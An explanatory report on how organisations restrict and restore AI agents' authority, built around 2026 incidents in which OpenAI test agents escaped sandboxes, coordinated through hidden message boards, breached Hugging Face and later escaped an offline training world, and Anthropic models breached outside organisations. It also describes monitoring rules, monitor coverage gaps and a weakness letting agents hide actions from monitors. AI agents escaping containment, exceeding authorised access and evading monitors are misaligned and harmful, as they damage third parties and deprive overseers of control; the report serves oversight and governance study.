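In July 2026, agents being tested at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, and the break-in led US banks to restrict their own agents. OpenAI restricted its agents, relaxed the restrictions over several weeks, and had to stop its most capable models again in September. Anthropic halted some of its own tests in the same period. Most of the evidence comes from the two companies' own accounts.

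### Slow to notice, quick to stop

The agents' task was to exploit a flaw in a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. They were supposed to work separately, each in a sandbox (an isolated virtual computer) with no internet access. But the sandboxes could reach a shared internal service for installing software, which could reach the internet.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an agent in a training run left a note for other agents on that service on May 12, and another used the service to reach the internet on May 26. An internal team saw some of this activity in late May, but its significance was not apparent to the people who led the response in July. On July 4, heavy use by the agents crashed the service. The next day, OpenAI opened a security incident. It closed one route to higher privileges, removed exposed credentials, and rebuilt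 the service by July 8, then resumed the tests. By the end of that day, agents had found another way onto the internet and set up a new message board.

The first response was prompt, but it treated the problem as a broken service and left the agents with the same task and the same connection to the shared service. Similarly, the retailer might close one fraudster's account but keep paying everyone else who told the same story.

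From July 10, the agents used credentials they had found exposed online, along with previously unknown flaws, to enter Hugging Face's servers and take a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on July 19, and the company began stopping the tests that day. It linked the intrusion to its agents on July 20 and said so publicly on July 21.

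OpenAI began stopping the tests on the day of the alert, 54 days after an agent first reached the internet. A faster shutdown after the alert would have saved hours at most, whereas acting on what the internal team saw in late May might have prevented the breach. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warning signs that the company missed or failed to act on.

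OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. The company told reporters that it had always watched its agents closely, but only for the "highest risk workloads", according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI apparently had not known that its agents were working together. Clem Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, told Fortune that watching agents' logs closely is "101 of agent monitoring".

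### Restoring work one job at a time

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, the company fairly quickly restored a more limited and secure way to execute code. Staff then reviewed each halted workload (an individual training, testing or research job) to decide whether it could resume. Some resumed under new controls, and others needed changes first.

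The new controls included stronger sandboxes, tighter limits on network access and fewer standing privileges. The strictest controls applied to cybersecurity work and to Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release. On August 7, OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks without a person guiding it.

OpenAI also paused some reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. The two-week pause applied to the latest models "intended for deployment". Its terms therefore did not cover models like the one behind most of the break-in, a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. OpenAI quarantined that model separately.

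| Date | What OpenAI restricted | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 | One route to higher privileges, and exposed credentials | Tests resumed, and agents were back on the internet by July 8 |
| After the breach | Research runs that could execute code or reach the internet | A narrower route opened, then workloads returned one by one |
| Two weeks, announced August 18 | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for deployment | Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls |
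| Until August 28 | The largest planned reinforcement learning run | It restarted under new safety and security requirements |
| September 20 | Training and internal use of the most capable models | Both resumed on October 1, with no live internet access in training |

Work resumed slowly. Forkast reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for upgrades on August 18, and quoted Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of alignment, as saying that "we are very far from everything running back to normal". OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirms that the largest run restarted on August 28, but that the company was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on September 1.

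OpenAI had already used a similar approach on a smaller scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model for long-running tasks that failed in new ways during limited internal use. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and restored limited access. It published this account on July 20, the same day it linked its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion. The earlier restriction covered staff use of one model, and OpenAI had evidently not applied its lessons to the cybersecurity tests.

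### The 30-minute rule

OpenAI's August 18 post also set out a new rule for escalation. It works in four steps:

1. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) that it generates.
2. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the full sequence of events.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system surfaces a concern.
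4. If the alert concerns a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They have 30 minutes to establish conclusively that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

The monitoring rule applies to all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved in the Hugging Face break-in. For Astra, OpenAI requires the monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

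The fourth step puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a run to continue. In late May, staff could see an agent reach the internet without having to stop the run. Under the new rule, if the monitoring had flagged that activity as a likely violation, the run would have had to stop unless someone could show "conclusively" that nothing was wrong. A team under pressure could still clear alerts too readily, much as reviewers approve requests out of habit, so the safeguard depends on how strictly teams apply that word.

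Under these targets, an activity could continue for about an hour after the system flags a concern. For the refund agent, which decides 100 claims a day, that would be about four refunds, worth around $1,500 at most. OpenAI's agents could do far more in an hour. During the break-in, one agent paused after reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, but resumed after another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline.

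OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. If so, an hour would have been quick enough. But the company had used the investigation's findings to improve the monitor's ability to recognise this type of behaviour, so the test may overstate how well the monitor would detect an unfamiliar kind of escape.

OpenAI has since moved towards stopping runs automatically. Its guidelines of September 29, described in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, propose an alert that automatically pauses the affected run and contacts someone on call. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which covers research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on that post, describes an automatic stop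 when monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet. Research jobs also have a mechanism that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, not counting the time needed to notice the problem and decide to act.

None of these limits helps with unmonitored activity. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofit AI safety groups, each sent a researcher into OpenAI between July 21 and August 11 to examine its monitoring. They estimated that only about 75% to 94% of traffic from internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model qualified for monitoring, according to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*. They also found a weakness that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their recent actions from being monitored. They assessed the monitoring system as it stood on July 21, and OpenAI was already expanding it while they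 worked.

### What the restrictions cost

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, meaning the computing used to run models rather than train them. The increase across all of the company's inference would be smaller if only part of it were monitored. For example, if monitored jobs made up 60% of the total, monitoring would add about 12%. OpenAI adds that the overhead varies substantially between workloads.

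The 20% covers looking for problems but not the restrictions that follow. OpenAI says these brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no amount. It moved staff to security, safety and alignment, and has reserved substantial computing power for agents that continuously attack its defences.

The restrictions also affect customers. OpenAI warned before releasing Astra that its safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. When the monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT, the user may be able to review the action and continue. In software that uses the model through OpenAI's programming interface, the task stops.

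An institution deciding whether to copy this system would also need to know how often its alerts are false. A system that wrongly paused a valuable run every day could disrupt much more work than one that did so every month, even if both had the same 20% overhead.

### The September recurrence

OpenAI removed live internet access from training and built what it calls an "offline world", a stored copy of web pages where models could practise browsing. On September 20, an internal research model used a configuration error to get out of the offline world. It gained limited internet access and reached a chatbot run by another company. The largest run had restarted 23 days earlier. OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models, and resumed both on October 1.

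Reports disagree about the date. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* puts the incident on September 2, but OpenAI's statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026), dates the pause to September 20. The company also says it resumed training 11 days after the pause began, which fits September 20.

Neither the model in the September incident nor the agents in July had permission to use the internet. The restriction failed because OpenAI had forbidden internet access without fully removing the means of getting it. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that, after the July breach, the company reduced the connections a model might use to reach the internet but kept some for services that measured performance, kept logs and checked identities. When OpenAI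 later had teams of its own agents attack the environment, they found weaknesses in almost all of these services.

OpenAI therefore spent most of the second pause strengthening the barrier. The attacking agents had also escaped from virtual machines and found ways to communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Before restarting, OpenAI patched software, tightened its networks and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. Its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, explains that models in development need different treatment from released ones, partly because they may not have finished their safety training.

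The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying it found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". This careful wording does not rule out a route that is difficult to use, or one that is easy to use but visible to the monitors. If a route is visible, safety depends on how quickly the monitoring leads to a stop. The result also depends on how good the attackers were, and OpenAI used its own models as the attackers.

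The September escape did less damage than the July one. In July, many agents worked together for days and entered another company's servers. In September, one model gained limited access, and OpenAI says it contained the incident. The difference could be due to better monitoring or to the model attempting less.

Reuters reported on September 28, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had reported that Astra did not try to attack surrounding systems in a test based on the Hugging Face incident. Good results for one version evidently do not carry over to the next, and the same problem arises when a supplier replaces the refund agent's model.

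OpenAI says it has since fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards. On October 22, METR and Redwood said they had not verified OpenAI's fixes for the monitoring flaws found in their review, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. That review ended on August 11, so it could not have tested the barriers that OpenAI rebuilt after September 20.

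Live internet access remains off in training, and OpenAI intends to keep it off until better safeguards "justify broader internet access". Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* notes that the company did not say what those improvements would be. The retailer's sales department could exploit similar wording by arguing that almost any improvement justifies a return to $375.

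### Anthropic's halt

Anthropic's models also gained unauthorised access to outside systems during testing, though without escaping from a sandbox. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), they had internet access by mistake during a test phase that should have had none. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) adds that the incidents dated back to April.

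Anthropic halted external cybersecurity evaluations on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face breach. It also paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Some were still paused on August 31, when Anthropic described these measures in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

The two causes call for different first remedies. If a test has internet access by mistake, the company can correct the setting and check its other tests for the same error. If an agent has defeated a barrier, the company needs a stronger one, and it cannot safely assume the new barrier will hold. But in both cases, once the models reached the internet, they did things nobody had authorised, so correcting the setting at Anthropic would not have dealt with the models' behaviour.

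The responses had more in common. Both companies restricted their riskiest work, resumed it in parts, and still had some training on hold at the end of August. Anthropic seems to have taken longer to notice its problem than to restrict its tests, since its earliest incident happened about three months before the halt.

### Limits that a company sets for itself

A company can restrict its own agents faster than an outsider can. OpenAI began stopping its tests on the day of the July 19 alert, two days before it told the public that its agents were involved. It also has the logs, staff and access needed to decide which workloads can safely resume. A regulator working from public information could only have stopped everything or waited.

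But OpenAI also sets the rules, looks for violations, imposes the restrictions and decides when to lift them. The people who restarted the tests on July 8 lacked information that another team at OpenAI already had. An independent reviewer might have asked whether anyone had seen the agents on the internet before. But a reviewer who depended on the same project team for information could also have missed something important, as NASA's did before the Challenger launch.

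Gina Neff, who directs a technology and democracy centre at the University of Cambridge, called the August announcement "safety by press release" and questioned whether companies' voluntary safeguards work without government oversight, tbreak reported. The analyst Zvi Mowshowitz was "very happy to see this" but said the details and follow-through mattered.

OpenAI's later conduct partly supports both. The company stopped its most capable models again in September and disclosed that its offline environment had failed. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the company has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. These steps were costly and embarrassing, so publicity is unlikely to have been the only motive. Neff's question about oversight still applies, because outsiders learned of the second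 restart three weeks after it happened and had no say in it.

The METR and Redwood review was a limited step towards outside checking. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. The reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed, although they expect future evaluations to be more transparent.

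In an essay on OpenAI's own website, the author writes that the company will "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but believes that broader interventions are required. One reason to agree is that a company that pauses alone falls behind competitors that continue, so it may become less willing to pause as competition grows. The 2026 pauses were too short to test this, since the longest lasted weeks.

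### The missing comparison

Measuring how much the restrictions reduced the risk would require knowing what the same agents would have done without them. OpenAI had one escape that led to a serious breach before the August pause and a smaller escape after it. Its models, sandboxes and monitoring all changed in between, so nobody can tell from these two events how much the pause itself reduced the risk.

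Anthropic does not provide the missing comparison because its incidents had a different cause, it used different models, and it introduced its own restrictions within days of OpenAI's. A useful comparison would need a similar group of agents that stayed unrestricted, and a responsible company would be reluctant to run one outside a simulation.

OpenAI could have gathered some evidence about the new controls as work resumed. If it had restored equally risky workloads in random order, it could have compared attempts to cross boundaries under the old and new controls, keeping both groups offline. Instead, it prioritized safety and alignment work and let other jobs return as they met the new requirements. This was a sensible way to limit risk, but it means the jobs that returned first probably differed from the others in ways that affect how often agents misbehave.

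Simulations allow a fairer comparison. After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model tries to compromise infrastructure during the same kind of cybersecurity task. It found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. This is good evidence that safeguards for released products can also help in research. In a separate simulation without those safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the off-limits systems in 56% of tests and Astra in none, which suggests that the choice of model matters too. Neither result measures the effect of a pause, because a pause gives a company time to add safeguards or improve a model but does neither by itself.

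## How does a temporary restriction become policy?

OpenAI's September pause lasted 11 days, but one restriction stayed in place longer. Two months later, IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report on the company's safety policy, still listed training without live internet access among its protections. OpenAI chose to keep that rule. A restriction can also become permanent because nobody reconsiders it, which could easily happen to the retailer's $100 limit on refunds unless a formal review requires someone to decide whether to keep it.

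### The steps of a review

The retailer imposed the $100 limit quickly, because the refund agent's error rate had risen to 6%. The review can take longer, and it has five steps:

1. State the cause. "Errors tripled" only describes the problem. A cause would be that fraudsters have started claiming for parcels that did arrive.
2. Decide whether the delegate or the grant was at fault.
3. Choose whether to keep, change or end the restriction.
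4. Record the reasons and the evidence for them.
5. Name an owner for the decision, and set a date when it expires.

To find out whether the grant or the agent was at fault, the retailer could give experienced clerks the same claims under the same rules. If the clerks also pay most of the false claims, the grant is at fault because it does not require anyone to check the courier's delivery record, and a better model would make the same payments. If the clerks reject most of the false claims, the agent is at fault, and the retailer needs a better agent or a smaller role for this one. Sometimes both are at fault, as when OpenAI's agents broke a ban on internet access that OpenAI had not fully enforced.

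Suppose the clerks do no better than the agent. The record of the review might look like this:

| Entry | Refund agent |
|---|---|
| Cause | False missing-parcel claims, which account for four of the six daily errors |
| Fault | The grant, which requires no delivery check |
| Decision | Replace the $100 limit with a staff check of the courier's record on every missing-parcel claim |
| Reason | Staff handle 10 extra claims a day instead of 40 |
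| What would reopen it | A new model, or errors above 4% on other claims |
| Owner | The refunds manager |
| Expiry | 90 days |

The entry on reopening follows a practice in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets AI safety laws in California and the European Union. When OpenAI accepts a model's risks, it documents its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification may no longer hold. Without this entry, the next reviewer at the retailer would know the rule but not whether the reason for it still applied.

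Buiting proposes a similar record, with a new version for every change to an agent's authority. Practitioners at the IT company CGI found the design coherent, but it depends on organisational arrangements that were often only partly in place. The evaluation took place before anyone had used the design in practice, and only six people answered its questionnaire.

### Sunset clauses

A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless someone renews it. If the $100 limit expires, the agent can pay $375 again, even if nobody has fixed anything. If the agent's grant of authority expires instead, it can pay nothing, and staff have 100 claims to handle the next morning. People would notice the lapsed grant within hours but might not notice the lapsed limit for months. When a delegate might do harm, it is therefore safer to let the grant expire automatically than the restriction. The restriction can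 instead have a date by which its owner must decide whether to keep it, and if the owner doesn't decide, the matter goes to the owner's manager.

Renewing a temporary measure can become routine. In the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, Congress set an expiry date for 16 surveillance powers, and in 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, perhaps with good reason. A measure can also lapse for reasons unrelated to its merits. The last of these powers expired in March 2020 because Congress could not agree on the terms of another renewal.

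OpenAI set no end date for its August restrictions. Business Today quotes Amelia Glaese, its vice president of research and safety, as saying that staff could not continue their work until the work met the new security requirements, however long that took. This keeps a restriction from lapsing while the danger remains, but it sets no date for reconsidering the requirements if they turn out to be stricter than necessary. The retailer could require evidence before lifting a limit and also set a date to review whether it is requiring the right evidence.

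### Recertification

Recertification means approving a grant of authority again, at fixed intervals or after certain changes. *Managing at the Jagged AI Frontier* (Holmström, 2026) proposes that a company write a "delegation contract" for each AI agent in a workflow. The contract is an internal record, not a legal agreement, and lists what the agent may and may not do, what evidence it needs before acting, who owns the arrangement, how to revoke it and how often to review it.

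The company would recertify the contract after a change to the model, its instructions, its data, its connections to other systems or company policy. An incident or an unexplained change in how often staff override the agent would also trigger a review. The reviewers could then renew, narrow, suspend or revoke the agent's authority. Holmström thinks the most dangerous case is an agent that performs well but has no written limits, because its success encourages people to give it more work.

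These triggers matter because fixed review dates can leave a change unreviewed for a long time. Suppose the retailer recertifies the refund agent every 90 days, and the supplier replaces the model the day after a review. If errors rise from two a day to six, the agent will make about 356 extra errors before the next review. Requiring a review whenever the model changes would prevent most of them. But triggers only work for changes that someone notices, and a new fraud method can go unnoticed, so the retailer needs the fixed dates as well.

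Recertification can also become a formality. Properly checking 300 decisions at ten minutes each takes 50 hours, and a manager without that time may copy the previous review's conclusion. Override rates can mislead too, since staff may override an agent less often because it has improved or because they have stopped reading its decisions. Holmström illustrates his proposal with a billing department but does not test it, so we don't know how often recertification would find a problem that ordinary monitoring had missed.

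### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI's main safety rules are in its *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025. The framework sets two thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A model that reaches the "High" threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) gives two reasons: OpenAI's Astra model might have reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, and another unreleased model had broken into Hugging Face. OpenAI stressed that the changes were part of a wider tightening, not simply a reaction to the break-in.

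According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI's chief scientist said nobody was monitoring the escaped model because the company had underestimated what it could do. That misjudgement was at least part of the cause, and the company's rules made it easier to make. Its framework focuses on release and generally requires safeguards during development only at the Critical level. A research model that OpenAI did not plan to release and had not rated Critical could therefore run without them.

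Astra reached the Critical threshold before OpenAI had finished rewriting the rules for that level. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected, but did not promise, to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. On September 1, two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it placed Astra at that level under the existing framework. It did add safeguards for Astra.

Four weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an activity is safe enough to proceed. OpenAI thinks such documentation should be required before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but it calls full safety cases, like those used in aviation and nuclear power, an aspiration. According to IT之家, OpenAI acknowledged in November that the process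 slows its releases.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a rewritten Preparedness Framework by the end of November 2026. Its new rules on monitoring, internet access and safety cases are spread over several posts. The company may be following them carefully, but an employee who wants to object to a training run has no single text to cite, and an outsider cannot easily tell which posts have replaced earlier ones.

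The Frontier Governance Framework requires OpenAI to assess it at least every 12 months and to publish material changes, with the reasons for them, within 30 days. The Preparedness Framework also calls for a yearly review but sets no deadline for publishing the result. California and EU law shaped the Frontier Governance Framework, whereas OpenAI wrote the Preparedness Framework for its own purposes. The difference suggests that legal duties can improve how a company keeps records, but it does not show that they improve the company's decisions.

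### When a review loosens the rules

The 2025 revision of the Preparedness Framework removed some limits. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a severe risk because it concluded that persuasion did not meet the framework's criteria. It planned to rely instead on its rules for model behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning, and investigations of misuse. Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) disagreed in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, arguing that the need for a wider response from society did not excuse OpenAI from acting. The company's legal framework still lists "harmful manipulation" as a risk, though OpenAI describes its approach as exploratory.

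The 2025 version also lets OpenAI reduce its safeguards if a competitor releases a comparably dangerous system without similar protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must then judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the reduction publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, which took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped that pledge. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies more on published plans for safety work and regular reports on risk.

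Anthropic mainly argued that a pause by one careful developer could make the world less safe, because less careful developers would continue and set the pace. It also argued that tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a dangerous threshold, and that one company might not be able to provide the strongest safeguards alone.

Chris Painter of METR worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could increase gradually and never set off an alarm, much as Vaughan found at NASA. Version 3.0 also removes the commitment to pause when competitors are close. That is when the pledge mattered most and would be hardest to keep, since a company that is far ahead loses little by pausing.

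Anthropic can fairly reply that a promise it would not keep protects nobody, and that changing the policy openly is better than breaking it. But this is a better defense of the revision's honesty than of its effect on safety. Competitors, customers and employees can no longer rely on Anthropic to stop in the circumstances the old pledge covered.

The company still halted some tests and training after its own incidents that summer. It also delayed the initial training of new frontier models by six weeks, a decision it described as independent of any security incident, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. These pauses show that a company may restrict itself without a pledge, but not what it would do if a pause threatened its market position, which is the situation the pledge was meant for.

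InfoCom reports that OpenAI has proposed shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passed each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in safety methods grew. OpenAI argues that common standards would keep cautious companies from losing ground to competitors, but the proposal leaves open who would enforce them.

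### Who can compel a restriction in the EU?

The EU's AI Act gives some of this power to public authorities. Four of its articles matter most here. Their status as of December 2026 was:

| Article | Who acts | What the article requires or allows | In application? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | The provider of a high-risk system | It must correct, withdraw, disable or recall a system that it has reason to think breaks the Act | Not yet |
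| 26 | The organisation using a high-risk system | It must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities if the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | Not yet |
| 79 | A national market surveillance authority | It can order a correction, withdrawal or recall, and impose its own ban or restriction if the company does not act | Yes |
| 93 | The European Commission | It can request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model | Yes |

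Articles 20 and 26 were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as credit scoring, and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The refund agent is probably not high-risk under the Act, so neither article would require the retailer to suspend it. An agent that decided which customers could buy on credit would probably be covered.

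The delay also weakens Article 79 for now. National authorities can act, but many of the requirements they would enforce against high-risk systems do not apply yet. They can still use the procedure against practices the Act already bans, such as certain forms of manipulation.

Under Article 79, a temporary restriction can also become a lasting one. An authority first evaluates the system and gives the company at most 15 working days to correct the problem. If the company does not, the authority can impose a provisional ban or restriction in its own country, and it must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, or 30 days for banned practices, the Act treats the measure as justified, and the other countries must take appropriate measures as well. Under a sunset clause, by contrast, the restriction would end if no one acted.

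Article 93 has applied since August 2, 2026. The Commission makes a "request", but a provider that ignores it risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also accept a provider's commitments and make them binding, which would turn a voluntary pause into an enforceable one. But the power to withdraw a model from the market does little about models that were never on the market, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face break-in.

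Courts can impose restrictions too. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November 2026. He alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control", and that OpenAI's culture puts growth ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these allegations, but a lawsuit can force a company to disclose records and answer questions, which a voluntary review cannot do.

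### Stopping AI in US government agencies

Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in April 2025, requires US federal agencies to safely stop any "high-impact" use of AI that does not comply with its rules, until it does. A use is high-impact when the AI's output is a main basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The agency must test the system before use, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train the people who run it, and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put these practices in place.

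As under ACCA, missing evidence is enough to justify a restriction, but here officials have to carry it out. An agency that has not tested a benefits system must stop using it, even if nobody has shown that the system makes bad decisions.

The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement in writing, on the grounds that meeting it would increase the overall risk or seriously impede critical work. Some waivers are sensible, because abruptly stopping a system that detects failures in air traffic equipment could be more dangerous than running it without one of the required documents. But an officer who helped introduce a system may consider its continued operation more critical than an outsider would.

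Compliance is hard to judge from outside because most of the evidence comes from the agencies. They publish yearly inventories of their AI uses, but an entry that reports a completed test does not show that the test was any good. If a use disappears from the inventory, the agency may have stopped it for failing to comply or dropped it because it cost too much. So the inventories cannot show how often agencies have stopped a use because of the duty. Better evidence would be a list, checked by an inspector general, that gives the date of each stop, the missing safeguard, and the official who ordered it.

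### Reviewing one's own delegation

An institution that gains from a delegation has a reason to conclude that it is working. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews proposed changes to the Preparedness Framework and makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive chooses, appoints the group's members and makes the final decision. The leadership can also decide without the group. The board can check the leadership by reversing a decision, but the board depends on the leadership for much of its information.

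The staff who assess risk can also lose influence inside the company. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

Outside assessors can reduce the conflict. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. They can receive unreleased models, training data, source code and monitoring systems, as each assessment requires. Apollo will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

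Several researchers consider this access too narrow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised evaluators "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the station that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

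Under the publication rules described in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. These terms make it harder to hide a bad result, but they leave OpenAI some control over the evidence that readers see, and the assessors have no power to order a restriction.

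A similar conflict can arise when a company supplies the measurement that would trigger a restriction on it. InfoCom reports that OpenAI would base its proposed capability limits partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's published scores come from internal code that outsiders cannot verify, and its chief scientist concedes that scores are hard to compare between laboratories.

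Under Holmström's approach, the retailer's refunds manager would own the agent's contract, because that person is closest to the consequences. Technical staff would supply evidence, risk and legal staff would review the terms, and a senior business owner would approve how independently the agent may act. But the refunds manager and the senior business owner may both have targets for fast refunds. The retailer could let the refunds manager propose a change and require someone without such a target to approve it.

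Finance is an obvious candidate to make the decision, but it has its own bias. Its reports include the $250 refund that went to a fraudster, but not the business lost when an honest customer waited a week for a refund and then shopped elsewhere. If finance alone decided, the $100 limit might stay long after the fraud had ended. Whoever approves the change should therefore see the costs of both delayed and wrong refunds, supplied by staff who report to neither department.

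## How is authority given back?

Suppose the retailer kept the $100 limit on refunds, and the sales department now wants the $375 limit back. The retailer made the cut within a day, using evidence from the refund agent's own decisions. It has no such evidence for reversing the cut, because the agent no longer decides claims above $100.

### Four routes back

Restoration returns withdrawn authority, in full or in stages. The retailer could arrange it in four ways:

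| Route | For the refund agent | What it invites |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry | The $375 limit returns after 90 days | Waiting, since nobody has to fix anything |
| Evidence | The limit returns when a sample shows few enough errors | Making the sample look good, for example by passing hard claims to staff |
| Stages | The limit rises to $200, then to $375 | Taking care only until the last stage is over |
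| Fresh application | The supplier applies again, as if the agent were new | Relaunching the agent under a new name to shed its record, or giving up |

The temptation falls mainly on the supplier and the sales department, which choose which version to submit and which figures to show.

Letting the restriction expire suits a temporary problem, such as a rush of unusual claims after Christmas. A fresh application makes sense when the supplier has rebuilt the agent so thoroughly that its old record means little. In most other cases the retailer needs evidence before restoring the limit, whether all at once or in stages. A governance graph can specify the required evidence in advance, perhaps with a stricter threshold for restoring authority than for removing it, but someone still has to collect it.

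### The missing record

How many correct decisions would show that the agent's error rate is back below 2%? If the true rate were 2%, the chance of 150 correct decisions in a row would be:

0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.048

If the agent makes 150 correct decisions in a row, its error rate is below 2% with about 95% confidence. With a $100 limit, the agent still decides about 60 claims a day, so 150 decisions would take two and a half days.

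Those decisions would all concern small refunds. Suppose the agent gets 1% of claims under $100 wrong and 13.5% of the 40 larger ones. Together, these account for the six errors a day that led to the cut. After the cut, its measured error rate falls from 6% to 1%, even though the agent has not improved. If the retailer took this as proof of recovery and restored the $375 limit, the agent would again make six errors a day.

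The restriction can also change who makes the claims. Fraudsters who want $300 now have to go through a clerk, so some will go elsewhere, and the agent's record will look better while they stay away.

A perfect run is a hard test to pass, even in the right range. An agent with a true error rate of 1%, half the rate at launch, would get through 150 decisions without a mistake only 22% of the time. The retailer could allow a few errors in a larger sample, but each extra decision takes a clerk about ten minutes to check.

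### Trials, supervised operation and simulation

In supervised operation, the agent recommends a decision on each of the day's 40 larger claims and a clerk decides. The agent would produce 150 recommendations in about four days without paying any claims. The clerk should decide before seeing the recommendation, or the retailer may measure how readily the clerk agrees with the agent. Fraudsters still face a clerk during this period, so the record doesn't show what they will do once the agent pays claims alone.

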